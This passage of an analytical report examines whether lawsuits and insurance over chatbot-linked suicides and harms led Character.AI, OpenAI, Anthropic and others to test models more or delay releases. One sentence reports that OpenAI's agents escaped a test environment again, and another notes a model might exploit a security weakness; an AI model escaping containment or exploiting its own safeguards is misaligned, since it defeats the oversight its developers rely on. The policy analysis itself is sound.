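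The evidence that liability produced the age limit is weak. The lawsuits may have been a major indirect cause, since they gave reporters and legislators a story. The Los Angeles Times credits the lawsuits with prompting California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety.

An age limit also does little to encourage testing. Character.AI reduced its risky activity by giving up its youngest users, but it could still offer adults the same chatbots. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the change did not remove the design features that make people, including those over 18, emotionally dependent. Garcia called the company's plan for checking ages "meaningless" unless it explained how the checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company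 in January 2026, complained that it had not banned children completely.

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with the families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies didn't publish the terms. By settling, they avoided a trial in which lawyers could have questioned witnesses under oath about what the companies had tested and why they had waited until October 2025 to change the rules for minors.

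### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. By then Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued the company. Pennsylvania sued because a chatbot had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

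Character.AI would have been losing money even without lawsuits. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026) cites court filings showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue grew during the year, but only to $5.3 million in August, so these two expenses alone exceeded revenue by more than $4 million a month. The company was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and the figures don't show how much of the difference went to lawyers and settlements.

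Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability can push a company out of the market, but better evidence of what happens to victims when a company runs out of money. The company estimated both its debts and its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. In early December it agreed to sell its app and business to a new company called Smirks and Pangs for $24.7 million in cash, plus other benefits that would bring the value of the bid to $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology.

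Together the two sales would bring in $44.7 million before bankruptcy costs, or 45 to 89 percent of the estimated debts. People with unpaid injury claims would usually be paid only after lenders with collateral. Buyers in bankruptcy sales can often take over a business without its old debts. If the court allows that here, the chatbots could keep operating under an owner that owes nothing for past injuries, though it could be liable for new ones.

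Character.ai made one change to its sale after legal pressure. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chat histories and asked the court to at least remove children's chats from any deal. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18 or data from them. This protects the children's privacy but doesn't make the chatbots safer. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

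### Raine v. OpenAI

The case against OpenAI is more directly about testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release the model he used, GPT-4o, later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new model on May 14. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

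If this is true, OpenAI behaved much as the theory of racing companies predicts, giving up weeks of testing to be first by a day. It also had little reason to expect damages, because Garcia did not sue Character.AI until five months later.

The Raines also argue that OpenAI's test results looked excellent because the tests left out the conditions in which vulnerable users were most at risk. ChatGPT encourages long conversations, but OpenAI seems to have judged a later model, GPT-5, almost entirely on its answers to single prompts, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by Tech Policy Press.

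OpenAI's monitoring records, as the Raines describe them, support this criticism. Its system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the system gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of zero. A test that scores one message at a time could miss a danger that is obvious from the whole conversation.

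The Raines still have to prove causation. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o by then. OpenAI could argue that another few weeks of red teaming in 2024 would not have found the problem. The Raines could answer that OpenAI then had eleven months to look for it. In its response to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to get help more than 100 times.

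The suit asked for several safeguards, including age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI soon introduced some of them:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Acknowledged, on the day of the suit, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations |
| September 2, 2025 | Announced parental controls, and said that the work was already under way |
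| September 29, 2025 | Introduced the parental controls |
| October 27, 2025 | Said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models |
| January 2026 | Began estimating which users are under 18 from the way they use ChatGPT |

The October announcement matters most here because it changed what OpenAI tests before a release. It came two months after the suit and dealt with the kind of harm the Raines had described. But the Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry in September, and OpenAI had already begun to change its tests in the spring. In April 2025, four months before the suit, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Afterwards, though no lawsuit over a death had forced it to, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even if the model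 did well on other measures. The evidence that the Raines' suit produced new testing is therefore weak, though better than for any of the changes at Character.AI.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, however, that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Garcia's suit was six months old by then, and if it had made OpenAI more cautious, the company didn't respond by giving testers more time.

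### Did the safeguards reach the people who sued?

Age limits and parental controls protect only some of the people in these cases. A California court has coordinated the suits against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases. Two of the dead were 16 and 17, and the other three were 23, 26 and 48, so no age limit would have applied to them.

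A newer suit suggests that the safeguards may fail for children too. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and estimates of users' ages. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age, that he asked it about suicide 23 days before his death, and that it never alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe. That would require testing, unlike most of the earlier remedies.

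OpenAI faces many other suits. In later cases, the families' lawyers have repeated the allegation about the one-week safety review. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds that, according to an employee, the company planned its launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe.

| Suit | Main allegation | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The chatbot's design contributed to a boy's suicide | Dismissed after a settlement |
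| Raine v. OpenAI | OpenAI rushed its safety tests | One of the coordinated cases in San Francisco |
| Estates of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | State and federal cases continuing side by side |
| Florida v. OpenAI | OpenAI misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is | Florida's request for outside oversight of new models pending |
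| Eight states v. OpenAI | False safety claims and too little testing | Filed on October 14, 2026 |
| Suits over a mass shooting in Canada | OpenAI failed to warn the authorities | OpenAI disputes that it had such a duty |

The coordinated cases have moved slowly. The judge did not approve a team of lawyers to lead them for the families until August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In December the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. OpenAI has released several new models in that time, and any estimate of how likely it is to have to pay is still a guess.

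One event can lead to more than one claim, as with the two suits over the Adams and Soelberg deaths. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate had sued in state court. The judge refused in April 2026 because ChatGPT might have encouraged harm to other people and harm to the user in different ways, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A developer that wanted to avoid both claims would need to test for both kinds of harm.

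The Canadian cases could affect what companies do about the dangers they detect. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. If OpenAI wins, monitoring users will carry less legal risk. If it loses, it will have a reason to respond faster to alarming conversations, but also a reason not to look for them, as with safety tests.

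### Verdicts against social media companies

AI companies can also learn from lawsuits against other technology companies. In early 2026, Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube were due to go on trial in Los Angeles over claims that they had designed their apps to be addictive and had harmed a young user. Snap and TikTok settled just before the trial began, according to the Associated Press article *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Meta and Google went to trial and lost in March. A jury in New Mexico also found against Meta that month.

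The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes a separate group of federal cases, with thousands of claims by individuals and others by attorneys general from dozens of states. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*, the companies were meanwhile preparing for more trials in Los Angeles, where the plaintiffs' lawyer wanted to combine the next two and Meta's lawyer called them fundamentally different.

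The verdicts make it more likely that AI companies will have to pay damages. They show that a jury can blame a product's design for a young person's psychological injuries, even when family, school and illness may have contributed. Chatbot companies may be in a weaker position than Meta, because American law shields websites from many suits over what their users post, but a chatbot generates its own replies.

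Character.AI and Google settled their chatbot cases a few weeks before the Los Angeles trial. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts them with the social media companies that were going to court. The two settling companies can't have been reacting to a verdict, since there wasn't one yet, but they may have feared one.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that the settlement with Meta may have encouraged the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. The states repeat many of the claims made against Meta, including that the company designed its product to keep users hooked and collected children's data without proper consent. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous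 agents.

However, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising more safety than it delivered, and a company could respond by promising less, which is much cheaper than testing more. The social media cases are evidence that AI companies have more to fear, but so far they don't show that any of these companies has tested a model for longer as a result.

### Releases and training runs that companies delayed

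Most of the well-known release delays of 2025 and 2026 had little to do with the injuries in these lawsuits. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that liability or insurance was a cause.

| Date | What the company did | Reason it gave | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, and released it in August | It wanted more safety tests, since nobody can recall such a model | None |
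| October 2025 | Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chats for minors | News reports and regulators' questions | Weak |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organizations | The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models | It needed additional safeguards | Weak |
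| November 2026 | Anthropic postponed training its next model and paused general release of new frontier models | Security, alignment and better filters against misuse | None |

OpenAI's 2025 delay fits the theory that a developer should test most carefully before a release it can't undo. But OpenAI had that reason to delay whether or not anyone could sue, and its reputation would also have suffered if criminals had misused the model.

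OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is the change most closely linked to a lawsuit. Florida had sued the company in June, and in September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After the filing, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Announcing the pause was useful in court, because a judge is less likely to forbid something the company has already stopped. But OpenAI's agents had also just escaped from a test environment again, which would be reason enough to stop. The company didn't attribute the pause to Florida, and said that rules should apply to the whole industry.

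Florida is asking for an injunction, which can stop a developer's work however profitable it is, whereas damages give the developer a reason to weigh harm against profit. Plaintiffs in several later suits have asked for similar orders. The eight states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. In November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models at all, quoting the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. California made narrower demands in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in. If developers come to expect such orders, lawsuits could delay training much more than damages have.

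### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

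Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. These steps affect when to train a model, when to sell it, and when to use it inside the company, and legal damages rarely affect all three decisions.

Amodei's stated reasons for the delay don't include liability or insurance, but these may have played some part, since Anthropic had warned investors a month earlier that it might be unable to insure some of its AI liabilities. The delay also helped Amodei's campaign for an industry-wide slowdown, because a company that has waited can more easily ask its rivals to wait. Without internal documents, these motives can't be distinguished from a sincere worry about safety, which would also explain everything Anthropic did.

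The delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and can use what it learns once training starts. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody can check it against what would have happened without the delay. A short delay could still prevent harm if Anthropic used it to fix a weakness that thieves or the model itself would have exploited.

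### What insurers have changed

None of the companies in the table named an insurer as the reason for its delay. OpenAI's idea of setting aside investors' money for claims would change who pays for accidents but would not make them less likely.

The best evidence that insurance has led an AI company to test its systems comes from ElevenLabs, whose agents were tested for the AIUC-1 certificate. The tests were required for the certificate, and the company's insurance policy was based on it, so the link between insurance and testing doesn't have to be inferred from timing. It is less clear how many of the tests ElevenLabs would have skipped otherwise, since it presumably tested its agents before it wanted a certificate. Insurance also may not have been the main motive, because customers may have valued the certificate more than the insurance. There is no sign that the tests delayed a release.

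An insurer could delay the release of an AI system without outsiders learning of its role. Underwriters negotiate with customers in private, and a developer whose insurer refused to renew its policy before seeing more test results would have no reason to tell its rivals. The developer could postpone the launch by a month and announce only that it needed more time for testing.
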